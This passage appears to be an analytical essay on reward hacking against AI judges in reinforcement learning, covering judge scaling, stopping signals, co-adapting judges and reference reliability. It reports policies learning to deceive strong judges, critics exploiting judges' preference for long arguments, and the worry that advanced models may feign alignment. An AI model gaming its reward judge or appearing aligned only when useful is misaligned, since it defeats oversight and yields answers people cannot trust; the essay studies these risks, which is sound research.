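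Scale AI's experiment avoids most of these problems, since only the judge differed between runs. But the two judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o-mini, differ in much more than size. They were trained differently, only gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini. The experiment is good evidence that a better judge helps, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the number of parameters.

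### Whether errors shrink faster than optimization grows

Optimists point out that judges improve as developers spend more computation on them. *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay, argues that solutions to AI safety should also scale with compute. Its examples include debates between AI assistants, which should become more trustworthy as they get longer and deeper, and models that reason about safety before they answer. A judge whose errors became rarer with every increase in size would fit this ideal. But the essay is about what researchers should aim for, so it is not evidence that larger judges will achieve it. The best support for that claim is the smooth decline of β in the 2022 experiments and results such as the sevenfold reduction in undeserved credits at Scale AI.

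The standard reply is that optimization grows as well. By the end of 2025 DeepSeek was spending more than 10% of its pretraining cost on post-training. It had also loosened the restraints on its policies. For R1-Zero and the first stage of R1, it set the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point. With V3.2, it found that mathematics training could go better with a weak KL penalty or none. (Mathematics has checkable answers, so this does not show that the same would be wise with a learned judge.)

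The two sides could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the judge's errors become rarer faster than the number of outputs grows. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute halves the share of outputs that the judge badly overrates, and the policy writes ten times as many outputs during training. The number of badly overrated outputs would then rise fivefold. If the share fell twentyfold instead, the number would halve. Nobody has measured these rates at frontier scale. The attack studies support the pessimists, since extra compute helped attackers more than it helped adversarial training, but those studies used small models.

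*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, traces reward hacking to compression. People care about many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and a judge reduces them all to one score. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can therefore get the same score, and a policy under strong optimization produces whichever is easier.

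I don't think compression by itself supports their conclusion. In their notation, the true objective is also a single number that depends on those features, so it too gives many different answers the same score. A judge causes trouble when it gives equal scores to answers whose true values differ. The survey lists limited model capacity, pass-or-fail checks and short context windows as reasons judges lose information. A larger judge with a longer context would reduce the first and third. But it could not recover something nobody told it to look for, such as the false statements that Scale AI's rubrics ignored.

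### Stopping before the decline

Developers don't need a judge that is safe under unlimited optimization if they can stop training in time, as DeepSeek did with R1. But it is hard to know when to stop. In all four of Scale AI's runs, the training judge's score was highest at or very near the last checkpoint, so a developer who watched only that score would have had little reason to stop earlier.

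The Scale AI researchers propose a stopping signal that requires no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and let it write ten answers to each prompt. Then they measure how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big],$$

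where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write, unprompted, the kind of answer it would write with the rubric in front of it. Within each run, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weaker judge it peaked in the middle of training, long before the judge's own score gave any warning.

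This is an advance for the hopeful side, because a developer can compute Δ without people or a panel of expensive models. But Δ measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric omits. Under the stronger judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model, so a developer relying on Δ would have continued training. The test also covers only two subjects and one 7B-parameter policy.

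Stopping early also can't raise the peak the way a stronger judge can, and a developer will be tempted to keep training if a competitor's judge allows much longer runs.

### Judges that improve with their policies

A judge can be updated while the policy learns. Gao and colleagues' formula predicted a large gain from refreshing reward models, and the designs of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 let the judge improve with the policy. Stephen McAleer argues for something similar in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk that Noam Brown gave on his behalf while noting his own disagreements. McAleer thinks monitoring by simpler models is inadequate because an advanced model could appear aligned only when doing so serves its goals. He proposes using a lot of compute to train agents that compete to produce and detect deception, and building methods such as debate into reinforcement learning.

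If he is right that weak overseers fail, developers have to scale their judges just to keep up. Even that may not be enough. The Fudan survey warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots and never remove them. The danger is greatest when both are the same network, as in DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek's human annotations could correct some of the shared mistakes, but the company presents needing only a few of them as an advantage of its method.

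Refreshing the judge works better when the new information comes from outside. Fresh human comparisons on the policy's latest answers can reveal a mistake that the judge and the policy share, as can test cases or a calculation that the judge does independently. A judge that learns only from its own verdicts has no such correction. McAleer's competing agents fall between these two cases. An opponent rewarded for exposing deception has an incentive to look for blind spots, but someone or something still has to decide whether it has found one. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments.

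### Attacks on capable systems

Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI helped train opponents to beat superhuman Go programs. In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, he asks whether the first models capable of serious, large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to the fairly simple jailbreaks that work today. He thinks the answer is far from obvious. Researchers have written about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples and still don't know how to prevent them, but more compute and data have solved problems that had resisted over a decade of research.

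Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training finds a strong judge's weaknesses, even for the same judge. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, an 8B policy learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b without training against it directly. When Scale AI trained a 7B policy directly against gpt-oss-120b, undeserved credits did not become more common.

Several differences could explain this. The judge in the first study gave a single score for the whole answer, while Scale AI's judge checked specific criteria one at a time, which makes it harder for an answer to score well just by seeming impressive. The first study may also have applied more optimization, since its deceptive strategies seem to have appeared only late in training. Scale AI also counted a credit as undeserved only when all three panel members rejected it, so it would not have counted a trick that fooled even one of them.

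### Agreement with a model and agreement with people

Nearly all the evidence that stronger judges resist overoptimization uses another model as the reference. In a small test, Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacker's answers and the judge's scores fixed, and changed only the configuration of the reference that decided whether an attack had succeeded. The success rate was 33.3% (15 of 45) with one configuration, 75.6% (34) with another and 66.7% (30) with a third. If changing the reference can more than double the measured success rate, comparisons between judges are meaningful only when the reference stays the same, and even then they may favour judges that resemble the reference.

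*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends model references. It scores the policy every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. The paper accepts that the stronger judge is not ground truth, but it looks only at whether the two score curves diverge. A fixed bias in a judge would shift its scores by the same amount throughout, so it couldn't create or hide a divergence.

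That is correct for a constant bias, but not for a shared bias that the policy learns to exploit more and more. Using a reference from another family makes shared biases less likely, but it did not rule them out in Zhou's experiments.

Scale AI's researchers checked their panel against people. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, its members scored 79.4 to 81.3 against human graders on medical and scientific criteria, about as well as human graders agree with one another, so an optimist can fairly say that no reference could do much better. But the check covered only decisions about individual criteria, so it can't show whether people would have liked the trained policy's answers overall, which is where judges with the rubric disagreed with judges without it.

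Human raters are also an imperfect reference. Chatbot Arena introduced its style correction because longer or better-formatted answers can win votes without having better content. A policy trained long enough against ordinary human votes would probably learn to exploit this preference too. A convincing test at frontier scale would need raters with the time and expertise to check whether the answers were true.
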